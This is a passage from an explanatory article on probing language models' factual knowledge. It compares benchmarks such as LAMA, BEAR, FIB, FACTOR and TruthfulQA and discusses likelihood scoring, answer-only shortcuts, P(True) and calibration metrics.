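| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
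| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the hand-written prompts on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement could come from the practice material. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that it brings out knowledge BERT already had. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a more capable program might predict some of the hard facts from the practice material too.

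One of the hard questions is which continent Snowdon is in. With the hand-written prompt, BERT answered "Wales", which is true but not a continent. With either AutoPrompt or OptiPrompt, it answered "Antarctica". A tuned prompt can therefore replace a reasonable answer with a bad guess while raising the overall score.

### From KAMEL to BEAR

KAMEL, a benchmark by Kalo and Fichtel, covers 234 relations and allows answers of any length. The model sees up to ten solved examples and then generates its answer. The largest model tested, Meta's OPT-13B, scored 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that the model gives.

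Broader coverage explains only part of the drop, since OPT-13B still scored just 24.0% on the relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA. Because Kalo and Fichtel sampled their facts at random, many of the facts are obscure, such as the neighbours of small municipalities. Random sampling also brought back the old imbalance towards a few common answers. OPT-13B scored 92% on continents, where "Antarctica" is again a very common answer, and 93% on animal breeds, where most of the subjects are Thoroughbred racehorses.

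BEAR, the source of the Uganda example, uses a fixed list of candidate answers, which can be any length. Wiland and colleagues chose its facts with LAMA's flaws in mind. They started with KAMEL's relations and removed about two-thirds. They dropped relations whose facts change, such as where a person lives, and relations for which Wikidata's lists are often incomplete, such as what an object is made of. They also removed subjects whose names resemble the answer and questions with more than one correct answer. To avoid obscure entries, they required at least 10,000 views on the relevant Wikipedia pages between 2016 and 2023.

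The standard version has 7,731 questions across 60 relations. For 46 of the relations, there are between 5 and 25 candidates, and each is correct equally often. For example, the continent relation has six equally common answers, so always choosing "Antarctica" would score only 17%. In the other 14 relations, each subject has a different answer, and there are up to 60 candidates. The false candidates are correct answers to other questions about the same relation. Each relation has three templates, and the final score averages over them.

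In the original 2024 results, Meta's Llama-2-13B scored highest of 22 models, at 66.9%, while random guessing would score 4.7%. If the model knew some of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would need to know about 65% of them to reach that score, so blind guessing adds little. Partial knowledge can inflate the score more, because a model that narrows 23 candidates down to five and then guesses will get one question in five right on average without knowing the answer.

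Larger models did better within each family. Scores for Meta's OPT models rose from 16.4% with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 47.9% with 30 billion. Newer models did much better for their size. Google's Gemma-2B, with two billion parameters, scored 51.5%. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2024, so 66.9% doesn't indicate how much current models know.

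In *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025) released software that runs BEAR on any model in Hugging Face's public library, along with a leaderboard. They also tested BERT-base on LAMA's facts with BEAR's scoring method, which separates the effect of the facts from that of the scoring. BERT-base got 31.3% of LAMA's facts right by filling in the blank and 40.5% by ranking a short list of candidates. On BEAR it scored 18.4%. Chance is around 4% or 5% on both sets when BERT ranks a short list, so BEAR is harder mainly because of its choice of facts.

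Because BEAR's answers are balanced, a tester can also measure how strongly a model favours one answer. Ploner and colleagues did this for continents by converting the scores into shares, as in the Uganda example, and averaging them over all the subjects. A perfect model would give each continent an equal average share. One version of RoBERTa favoured South America and Antarctica, and GPT-2 favoured Europe.

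They then replaced the real subjects with vague ones such as "it" and "the region". With these subjects, Mistral-7B favoured Europe even more strongly than GPT-2 did. Yet with real subjects it named the right continent 98% of the time, against 62% for GPT-2. A strong preference for one answer therefore doesn't rule out knowledge, because information about the subject can outweigh it. The preference leads to wrong answers when the model has learned little about the subject, which is also when an unbalanced test would reward it.

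The scores also depend on a model's training data. Training GPT-2 further on scientific abstracts raised its results on BEAR's scientific questions. Further training on Wikipedia text gave the largest overall improvement, but BEAR probably favours models trained on a lot of Wikipedia, because its facts come from Wikidata and its subjects have popular Wikipedia pages.

### Examples instead of templates

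BEAR averages over three templates to reduce the influence of any one, but people still have to write them. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, use no templates. Their input is a list of subjects and objects with nothing in between, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer from the pattern that a birth year comes next. Wu and colleagues use 50 such pairs and compare the summed log-likelihoods of 100 candidates, 99 of them false.

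On 12 relations and four models, this method averaged 78% correct, compared with 71% for hand-written prompts and 50% for prompts mined from text. The comparison favors the new method because some of the competing prompts were very poor. One hand-written prompt, meant to get the model to say what kind of thing a subject is, was the subject's name followed by "means". A mined prompt for capitals ended in "united states embassy in". The competing prompts also included no examples. When Wu and colleagues put prompt words between the 50 pairs for one relation, the results changed little. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the examples and much less from leaving out the words.

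The examples have to be true. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years and replaced 40 of them with invented people. This hardly affected the probabilities the model gave to the remaining laureates' birth years. When they instead gave 40 real laureates the wrong birth years, the probabilities of the correct years near them in the list fell sharply.

Wu and colleagues tested 49 models on 20,000 facts across 50 relations. Several of these models also have BEAR scores:

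| Model | BEAR (Wiland and colleagues) | 50 examples (Wu and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | 16.4% | 43.0% |
| OPT-30B | 47.9% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 51.5% | 66.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.9% | 77.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| Random guessing | 4.7% | 1% |

The smallest model gains the most, although it has to choose among far more candidates. The examples may make the question clearer, but they can also show the model which answers are common, as the practice facts did for tuned prompts. Some questions must also contain clues. Accuracy on publication dates averaged 99.2% over all the models, so even the weakest must have got at least 60% right. That model may have had just 70 million parameters and is unlikely to have memorised so many dates. One possible explanation is that the subject's name includes the year, since the facts come from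 the same collection as LAMA's, which has many revealing names. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for this test, and the differences between large models are more informative than the absolute scores.

Instruction-tuned models usually scored lower than their base models. Mistral-7B fell from 79% to 64% in one instruction-tuned version and to 75% in another, while one version of the larger Mixtral model stayed at about 83%. Wu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduces the knowledge that testers can extract. The scores support this, but the tuned models may still store the facts. They have been trained further to answer requests and may simply be worse at continuing a bare list of names and dates.

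Wu and colleagues also report that large models miss many facts that smaller models in the same family know, but their calculation probably has the two models the wrong way round. They report that the largest Pythia model knows only 40% of the facts the smallest one knows. But the largest model got 65% of all the facts right, so it would have to do worse on facts the smallest model knew than on the rest. The same pattern appears in all six families they compare. The figures make sense if they instead give the share of the large model's facts that the small one knows, in which case they are not evidence that larger models miss what smaller ones know.

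### The cost of scoring every pair

BEAR's method requires a separate sentence for every combination of question and candidate. BEAR's candidate lists are short, so this comes to a manageable total of roughly 200,000 sentences per template. WN18RR, a collection of relations between word meanings, has 93,003 questions with about 41,000 candidates each, or 3.8 billion combinations. Jinno and colleagues timed BEAR's software on up to 151 of these questions and estimated that the full set would take about 330 days with the smallest GPT-2 model on one graphics card. The slope in their plot, 274 seconds per question, implies 295 days, but both are impractical.

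Their own method, DEER, finished in 16 minutes. It processes each question and each candidate once, which takes about 134,000 runs of the model, so the work grows with the sum of the two numbers instead of their product. For each candidate, DEER gives the model a text that asks for the candidate's meaning in one word, then takes the vector that the model would normally use to predict the next token. For each question, it gives the model eight example facts and an unfinished one, such as "(deer, hypernym,", where "hypernym" means a broader category, and takes the corresponding vector. The candidate whose vector is closest in direction to the question's vector ranks first.

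DEER ranks answers without computing their probabilities, so whether it can replace a likelihood probe depends on how well their rankings agree. Jinno and colleagues correlated the logarithms of its ranks with those from LAMA's method on questions with single-token answers. On WN18RR, the correlation was 0.496 with the smallest OPT model and reached 0.804 with one of 6.7 billion parameters. It reached 0.900 on another collection, but that test had only 98 questions. Some agreement is expected because both methods used the same prompt and question vector.

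DEER's agreement with the other methods is also weaker on the most important comparisons. With the larger OPT model on WN18RR, LAMA's method ranked the correct answer first for 22% of the questions, while DEER did so for only 9%. On four relations from BEAR's data, the correlation between DEER's ranks and BEAR's ranged from 0.09 to 0.36. DEER may be useful for finding broad gaps in a large database, but these results don't support using it to decide whether a model knows a particular fact.

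### Facts that a blank does not bring out

Because every candidate fits the question, a ranking can detect knowledge in a model that no longer fills in blanks sensibly. Ploner and colleagues showed this by training BERT-base on several batches of scientific abstracts and retesting it on LAMA's facts after each batch. Its accuracy at filling in the blank fell to 24% of the original level after the first batch and 4% after the fourth. Its accuracy at ranking a list of candidates fell less, to 72% and 39% of the original level.

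Part of the gap arises because guessing from a short list sometimes succeeds. But the training also led BERT to give the wrong kind of word. Afterward, its top completions for "The native language of Marie Curie is" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". These words suit a scientific abstract and are little evidence of whether BERT still linked Curie with Polish. The ranking excludes them and compares Polish only with other languages.

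A ranking still tests a fact only in the form the tester presents. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the input "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany". A model that continues with "Berlin" has learned that Berlin is to Germany as Paris is to France, but it may not connect this relation with the word "capital". Completing "The capital of Germany is" correctly does require that connection, though the model may still not link the fact to the parallel one about France. Neither result guarantees that the model could use the fact to work out where Germany's parliament meets.

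## Benchmarks that compare a true text with an altered false one

LAMA and BEAR test facts that fit a short template, so their candidates are usually single names. A news summary or an encyclopedia sentence makes several claims at once, and a false version may get only one of them wrong. FIB, FACTOR and TruthfulQA, three benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, test models on texts of this kind. Their original results are mainly of historical interest because the models are now several generations old. The designs are still instructive because each benchmark gets its false texts from a different source, and that choice can determine which model scores highest.

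### Summaries of the same article

FIB, the set of news summaries that Tam and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, tests agreement with a document. A summary counts as consistent only if a reader could infer everything in it from the article, so a true detail that the article doesn't support makes the summary inconsistent.

The articles come from two older collections. XSum pairs BBC articles with short, reworded summaries, and CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with summaries of several sentences. Many of the published summaries contain details that are missing from the article, so Tam and colleagues edited roughly 90% of the XSum summaries and 30% of the CNN/DM ones. For example, they shortened a statement that a five-year-old girl was found with her dead father in a crashed car to say only that a girl has been found in a crashed car.

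The false summaries are real mistakes made by 22 summarisation programs. Seven generated new wording to summarise XSum articles, and fifteen copied passages from CNN/DM articles. Two annotators judged each XSum summary, agreeing 91.3% of the time and discussing any disagreement, while most of the CNN/DM judgements came from an earlier study. Each false summary is paired with the human summary of the same article, giving 3,124 pairs for 500 XSum articles and 457 pairs for 96 CNN/DM articles. Seven programs each summarising 500 articles produce 3,500 summaries, so the annotators judged 89% of the XSum programs' summaries inconsistent.

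Tam and colleagues tested 23 models from six families, with between one billion and 176 billion parameters. They used length-normalised PMI and took the median result of three prompts. Guessing would score 50%. On XSum, the largest model, the open multilingual BLOOM, gave the human summary the higher score in 72.4% of pairs. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, did best with 75.4%. Larger models did slightly better within most families. Meta's OPT models, for example, rose from 69.7% with 1.3 billion parameters to 75.1% with 175 billion.

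These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rule (with the plain sum, BLOOM falls to 48.6%), and they also mix easy pairs with hard ones. A control helps to separate the effect of truth from that of style. Tam and colleagues also compared the human summaries with the 376 program-written XSum summaries that were consistent. If BLOOM merely liked or disliked a program's style, it should choose the human summary equally often whether the program had made a mistake or not. The table gives the share of pairs in which BLOOM scored the human summary higher:

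| Program that wrote the other summary | Other summary is false | Other summary is consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-560M | 92.7% | 71.4% |
| T5-large | 85.1% | 70.6% |
| BART-base | 72.1% | 56.8% |
| distil-BART | 65.1% | 51.1% |
| BART-large | 65.0% | 41.9% |
| distil-PEGASUS | 62.9% | 27.0% |
| PEGASUS | 59.6% | 25.8% |
| All | 72.4% | 46.2% |

For every program, BLOOM chose the human summary more often when the program's summary was false than when it was correct, by 14 to 36 points. This difference is better evidence than the 72.4% that BLOOM's scores respond to the article's content, although 376 summaries are not many and a program may make fewer mistakes on simpler articles. BLOOM chose the human summary over PEGASUS's false ones only 59.6% of the time, but it strongly favoured PEGASUS's summaries when they were correct. Much of the 92.7% against BLOOM-560M comes from the low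 scores BLOOM gives that program's writing in general.

### A preference for copied text

On CNN/DM, the result seems to reverse. BLOOM scored the human summary higher in only 9.6% of pairs according to the paper's text, or 9.2% according to its full results. No model exceeded 18%. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that language models nearly always score the false summary higher.

The same control rules that out. When the copied summary was consistent with the article, BLOOM chose the human summary 10.8% of the time, so it favoured the copied text in about nine pairs out of ten whether or not that text was faithful. Scoring by plain log-likelihood raises the rate of choosing the human summary to about 17% in both cases, with no gap between them. On XSum the gap was 26 points.

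A summary can contradict an article even when every sentence is copied from it. One of the articles reports that a California commission ordered the energy company PG&E to pay a penalty. The copied summary puts a sentence about the commission directly before a quotation from PG&E's chief executive, so "we have worked hard to do the right thing" seems to come from the commission. The high score that copied text gets can easily hide any effect of this misleading combination. To find out whether BLOOM can detect such errors, a tester would have to compare two copied summaries, one faithful and one misleading.

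The source of the false text can also change which model scores higher. T0, an instruction-tuned model, scored 46.6% on XSum, well below BLOOM. Tam and colleagues suspect this is because T0's training included XSum's published summaries, many of which are inconsistent. But when the false summaries came from the program that swaps names and negates verbs, T0 scored 89.8% and BLOOM 75.1%. A third method hides most of the names in a human summary and lets a model fill them in, often wrongly. On those summaries, BLOOM again scored higher, with 88.1% to T0's 83.9%.

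A model is at a disadvantage when the false text is its own. Tam and colleagues had the seven XSum models score one another's mistakes. PEGASUS scored the human summary above T5-large's false ones 96.9% of the time, but above its own false ones only 22.8% of the time. On their own mistakes, every model was below a third except BLOOM-560M, at 52.8%. With the mean log-likelihood, the figure was at most 0.4% for all seven. This is almost inevitable, since each model wrote its summary by choosing the most probable token at every step. But it means that a tester who collects false candidates from one model and then compares that model with others is not giving them the same test.

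### Changing one detail in a true sentence

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, controlled the false text more closely. Their method, FACTOR, turns a collection of documents, assumed to be accurate, into a test of factual accuracy. The tester gives the model the text before a certain sentence, then scores four versions of that sentence, the original and three false variants, by their mean log-probability per token. The model is right if the original scores highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

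To make the variants, a program picks one sentence of at least ten words from each document and checks which kinds of error it allows. An error in a pronoun, for instance, needs a sentence with a pronoun. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, then writes several contradictions. For each one it has to state the planned edit before writing the whole sentence, which keeps the changes small. One original says that a man named Donne, after his term in the Cook Islands, became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. These are the five types of error, with their shares in a hand-checked sample of the Wikipedia test:

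| Error type | What changes | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | He became the Queen's Representative | 42.8% |
| Predicate | What happened | He declined the position | 25.4% |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | 1987 instead of 1985 | 24.2% |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "She" instead of "he" | 4.4% |
| Link | The order or cause of events | Before his term instead of after it | 3.2% |

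Two filters remove poor variants. A model that detects contradictions must give at least a 60% probability that the variant contradicts the original. For coreference errors the threshold is 30%, because the stricter one would have removed 87.5% of them. The other filter checks fluency with the smallest GPT-2 model. A variant $c$ passes if

$$\frac{\log P(c)}{|c|}>\frac{\log P(c^+)}{|c^+|}-0.2$$

where $c^+$ is the original sentence and the vertical bars give the number of tokens. The program then picks three of the remaining variants, of different error types if possible.

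A gap of 0.2 per token adds up to 5 over 25 tokens, so a variant can pass even if GPT-2 assigns the original almost 150 times the probability. Some of the true sentence's advantage may therefore still come from fluency. Scoring the four versions without the preceding text would show how much.

In the hand-checked Wikipedia sample, 97.6% of the variants were false and 94.0% were fluent, but only 87.4% were self-consistent. A model could reject some of the inconsistent ones by logic alone, such as one in which a couple marry in 2010 and divorce in 2009.

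Muhlgay and colleagues built three tests this way: 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news and 236 from long answers to experts' questions. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, none of which had trained on the source documents. Larger models generally did better. The highest scores were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on the expert answers. Giving the models related Wikipedia passages raised their scores on the Wikipedia test.

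The news articles in FACTOR were newer than the models' training data, so the models can't have memorised the reported events. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that the text before the tested sentence often implies the true version. If so, part of a FACTOR score reflects the ability to follow a story rather than recall of stored facts.

FACTOR ranks most pairs of models in the same order as perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, but the two sometimes disagree. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative mean log-probability per token, so lower is better. GPT-J had a perplexity of 7.4 on Wikipedia articles, slightly better than the 7.6 of OPT-66B, a model eleven times its size. Yet OPT-66B scored 57.7% on FACTOR's Wikipedia test and GPT-J scored 53.5%. With almost 3,000 examples, a gap of four points is unlikely to be chance. Perplexity averages over every token, and most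 tokens depend more on grammar and style than on facts, whereas FACTOR compares sentences that are nearly identical apart from one claim.

Other researchers soon ran the Wikipedia and news tests on Meta's LLaMA models. Muhlgay and colleagues cite two papers that did so and found similar trends, *DoLa* (2023) and *SH2* (2024), both on making generated text more truthful.

### What the models wrote about the same facts

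Muhlgay and colleagues tested whether FACTOR scores are related to what a model writes, using GPT-J and OPT-66B. For each model, they took 100 pairs in which it had scored the true sentence above a false variant, and 100 in which it had scored the false one higher. They gave the model the document up to the point where the two sentences diverge, ending with words such as "After completing his term, he", and had it write three continuations for each pair, for a total of 1,200 texts across the two models.

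Annotators then judged whether each text stated the fact correctly, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The last group, labelled neutral, was the largest for both models:

| Model and scored preference | True | False | Neutral | True, leaving out neutral texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-66B, true sentence higher | 21.4% | 24.5% | 54.1% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B, false sentence higher | 2.1% | 42.8% | 55.1% | 4.6% |
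| GPT-J, true sentence higher | 11.3% | 26.3% | 62.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J, false sentence higher | 5.4% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 10.5% |

A model's preference clearly helps predict whether the text it generates will be true. When OPT-66B had preferred the true sentence, the relevant texts it generated were about ten times as likely to be true, and for GPT-J the ratio was about three. But both models wrote more false statements than true ones even about facts they had ranked correctly. For example, a model that ranks the correct year, 1985, above 1987 can still write a different wrong year, such as 1983.

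The figures are based on roughly 460 of the 1,200 texts, because Muhlgay and colleagues discarded 14.5% as unusable and over half of the remainder were neutral. If each group lost the same share, the 4.6% for OPT-66B represents about five true texts. The large difference between the groups is hard to dismiss, but the exact ratio of ten to one is uncertain.

Muhlgay and colleagues also weighted the groups by how common each outcome is on the full Wikipedia test. This gives 38.8% true statements for OPT-66B and 24.8% for GPT-J, again excluding neutral texts. They conclude that FACTOR is a better guide to truthful writing than perplexity, which is almost equal for the two models.

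That conclusion is weaker than the one about preferences within a model. The weighted figures imply that both models preferred the true sentence in about four-fifths of the pairs. Most of the 14-point gap therefore comes from what they wrote about facts they had ranked correctly, where OPT-66B was right 46.6% of the time and GPT-J 30.0%. OPT-66B had the higher FACTOR score and also wrote more truthfully, but two models are too few to show that a higher score generally predicts more truthful writing.

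### Falsehoods that people often repeat

FACTOR's false sentences, such as the claim that Donne became Chief Justice in 1987, are new, so a model that simply reproduces what people write will tend to favour the true one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) instead tests false answers that people often repeat. Its 817 questions concern misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories, such as what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. Lin and colleagues call the false answers they targeted imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are probable given a model's training text.

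TruthfulQA was mainly a test of written answers, but it included a likelihood probe. Each question comes with a set $T$ of true answers and a set $F$ of false ones. The tester scores every answer separately after the question $q$ and calculates the true answers' share of the total probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{a\in T}P(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a\in T}P(a\mid q)+\sum_{a\in F}P(a\mid q)}$$

Like the shares in the Uganda example, this score depends on which answers the tester lists, so adding another wording of the false belief would lower it. A simpler version, MC1, uses one true answer and several false ones and checks whether the true one has the highest log-probability.

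No model did significantly better than guessing on the likelihood probe, and most did worse. Larger models did worse than smaller ones. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 12% lower than a related model with 125 million parameters. Larger models also did worse on written answers. The smallest GPT-3 model answered the mirror question by describing a mirror as a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

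Truthfulness also declined with size in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which Lin and colleagues hadn't used to select questions. The decline therefore isn't explained by their discarding questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, though this could have made that model look worse than it was. The questions' wording doesn't explain the decline either, because larger models gave more truthful answers than smaller ones when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia.

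A model can score low on the likelihood probe even if it has learned the true answer. For example, it may have learned both that broken mirrors bring bad luck in folklore and that they don't in reality. When given only the question, it assigns the higher probability to whichever answer it predicts will appear in the text, even if that answer is false.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that larger base models no longer seem to do worse than smaller ones, although it is unclear how far this holds for written answers. Chat models do considerably better than base models of similar general ability, which the paper attributes to their further training. On a new version with two answers per question, the strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably already close to human performance.

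### Answers that differ in more than truth

The creators made the new version because many testers had begun showing the model all the answers and asking it to pick one, instead of scoring each answer separately. Lin and colleagues had included several wordings of the same misconception to help with grading written answers. When the answers appear together, these repetitions are a clue, because if only one answer can be right, three that mean much the same thing are probably all wrong.

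In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), calculated that simple rules could in theory get 79.6% of the questions right without using the question. The original likelihood probe doesn't have this particular weakness, because the model is never shown the other answers.

The new version of TruthfulQA pairs one true answer with one false one, of similar length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version. The creators conclude that models had not been exploiting the repetitions much and that past results are likely valid. The higher scores are weak support for this, since guessing scores 50% with two answers but at most 20% with five or six. The old version remains useful to researchers because AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford data page, provides the results of 150 models on each of its 817 questions.

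Two answers can still differ in ways unrelated to truth. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025) trained a small language model to choose between the answers without seeing the question. It got 83% right on questions it had not trained on. Not all of that accuracy reflects a flaw in the benchmark. The statement "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is recognisably false without any question, so the model may have used factual knowledge as well as style.

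In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ruled out factual knowledge as the source of accuracy by using a simple statistical classifier with just six measurements of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of words. The classifier, which also never saw the question, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, against 50% for guessing. Negation was the strongest clue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is because the questions ask about misconceptions, so the truthful reply is often "No".

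Other benchmarks also have the problem, and it is sometimes worse. Namjoo and colleagues measured it with AUROC, which is 0.5 when a classifier can't tell true from false and 1 when it separates them perfectly. They found an AUROC of 0.715 for TruthfulQA's pairs. For HaluEval QA, a benchmark of correct and invented answers, it was 0.973, mostly because the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

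The problem can be worse when a model writes the false answers. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo had written extra wrong options to bring the total to ten and guessing would score only 10%. In FACTOR, too, people wrote the true sentences and a model wrote the false ones, but the benchmark's small edits and fluency filter should reduce the effect.

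A model that tends to assign high probability to denials will score well on TruthfulQA, where "No" is usually right, even though it can't learn this from the answer key in a likelihood probe. Similarly, a model that tends to assign high probability to "Antarctica" will score well on LAMA's continent questions.

Namjoo and colleagues tried to remove such clues by repeatedly deleting the pair that helped their classifier most. They kept 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier's AUROC was only 0.528. The ranking of 14 open-weight models hardly changed (correlation 0.915), which suggests that the clues had little effect on which models scored best.

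Deleting pairs removes only the clues that the tester measures. Researchers had earlier made GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, partly to stop models from answering without the question. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

Another approach is to reverse the clues. Namjoo and colleagues used a language model to help write 131 questions in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and extra length. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these right. Training it on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0%, which is still no better than guessing. The same questions would suit a likelihood test. If a model gave the true answers higher probability as often as it did on TruthfulQA, a bias towards denials could not explain its score.

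## Scoring one statement without alternatives

FIB and FACTOR compare several versions of a text, so anything that raises every version's score equally cancels out. A tester who has only one claim, such as a sentence from a chatbot's reply, has nothing to compare it with. The claim's log-likelihood alone is a poor guide to whether it is factual, which in this section means that it agrees with the world. A model may well give "Paris is the capital of Italy" a higher probability than "Thimphu is the capital of Bhutan" because people write about Paris far more often.

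Linguists face the same problem when judging grammar by probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as depending on both its message and its grammar. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct and "He went to the store herself" is not, but the incorrect sentence may score higher because sentences about an unnamed "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia. When Hu and colleagues compared closely matched pairs, two models gave the correct sentence the higher score about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by score alone, AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even after adjusting for length and word frequency. Truth may be harder to detect than grammaticality because a true claim and a false one always carry different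 messages, whereas a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one can carry the same message.

Raw likelihood can work when all the statements share a template. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the largest Llama 2 model to score sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The correlation between log-probability and truth was 0.85 for these sentences and 0.95 for statements about what Spanish words mean. Adding "not" to the sentences changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country was still France. The model's probabilities followed the association between Paris and France, which matches the truth only in the sentence without "not".

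In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested single statements on a larger scale. They took 6,800 of LAMA's facts, made a false version of each by swapping the object, and scored every statement separately with eight models. The mean log-probability per token separated true statements from false ones only slightly better than chance. With instruction-tuned models, asking whether the statement was true and using the probability of "Yes" worked better. The mean log-probability did better only with base models.

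### Discrimination and calibration

Scores for single claims can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how reliably true claims score above false ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim outscores a randomly chosen false one. Calibration is how well the scores work as probabilities, so that about 70% of the claims scored at 0.7 are true. Discrimination is enough for an editor who wants to check the most doubtful sentences first, but an editor who wants to print any claim with at least a 95% chance of being true also needs calibration.

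The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the $N$ claims into bins by score, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its claims that are true:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share true}_m-\text{mean score}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of claims in bin $m$, and zero is perfect. The Brier score, which reflects both properties, is the average squared difference between a claim's score and the right answer (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Lower Brier scores are better.

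Suppose half the claims in a test are true. A method that gives every claim 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't separate true claims from false ones. A method that gives every true claim 0.65 and every false one 0.55 has a perfect AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.45. The Brier score is 0.25 for the first method and about 0.21 for the second. A low ECE is therefore little evidence of a good method unless the scores also discriminate between true and false claims.

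### Asking the model for a verdict

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), a study from Anthropic, introduced P(True). The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, lists "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The tester then looks up the probability the model assigns to "(A)", without generating any text. This method needs no alternative answers because the two verdicts serve as the candidates.

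Researchers scored single statements partly because a model can choose well from a list without being able to judge each answer independently. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each exam question in a set with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely.

The same model did much better with True and False. On a mix of correct and randomly chosen incorrect answers from many tests, its scores were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It did worse on answers it had generated itself. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes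 are answers it had assigned a fairly high probability.

P(True) can also be low because the model expects neither verdict. It may give most of the probability to a word such as "Well". Many testers therefore use a normalised version, which considers only the two verdicts:

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

Even after normalising, the result still depends on how the tester asks. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six instruction-tuned models the same answers, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. P(True) averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

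The language of the instruction also affects the score. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and answers fixed and translated only the request for a verdict. One correct French answer scored 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. That case is extreme, but averaged over ten models, the instruction's language still changed ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by at most 0.02.

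When a model states its confidence as a number, that number also depends on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 how likely their own answers were to be correct. Rewording the request without changing its meaning changed the number by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. The study used only 99 questions, so these percentages are rough.

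Instruction tuning tends to harm the calibration of P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about each of the four options of an exam question separately, so a quarter of the options they judged were correct. Averaged over six models, the expected calibration error was 0.10 for the base versions and 0.29 for the tuned versions in chat format.

A base model can be well calibrated even when its scores are barely informative. The smallest Gemma 3 model tested had an ECE of only 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.188. Giving every answer a probability of 25% would score 0.1875, so the model's scores were hardly more informative than a constant. The larger Llama 3.1 model had nearly the same ECE, 0.03, but its Brier score was 0.099, which a constant could not achieve.

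### Announcing the verdict first

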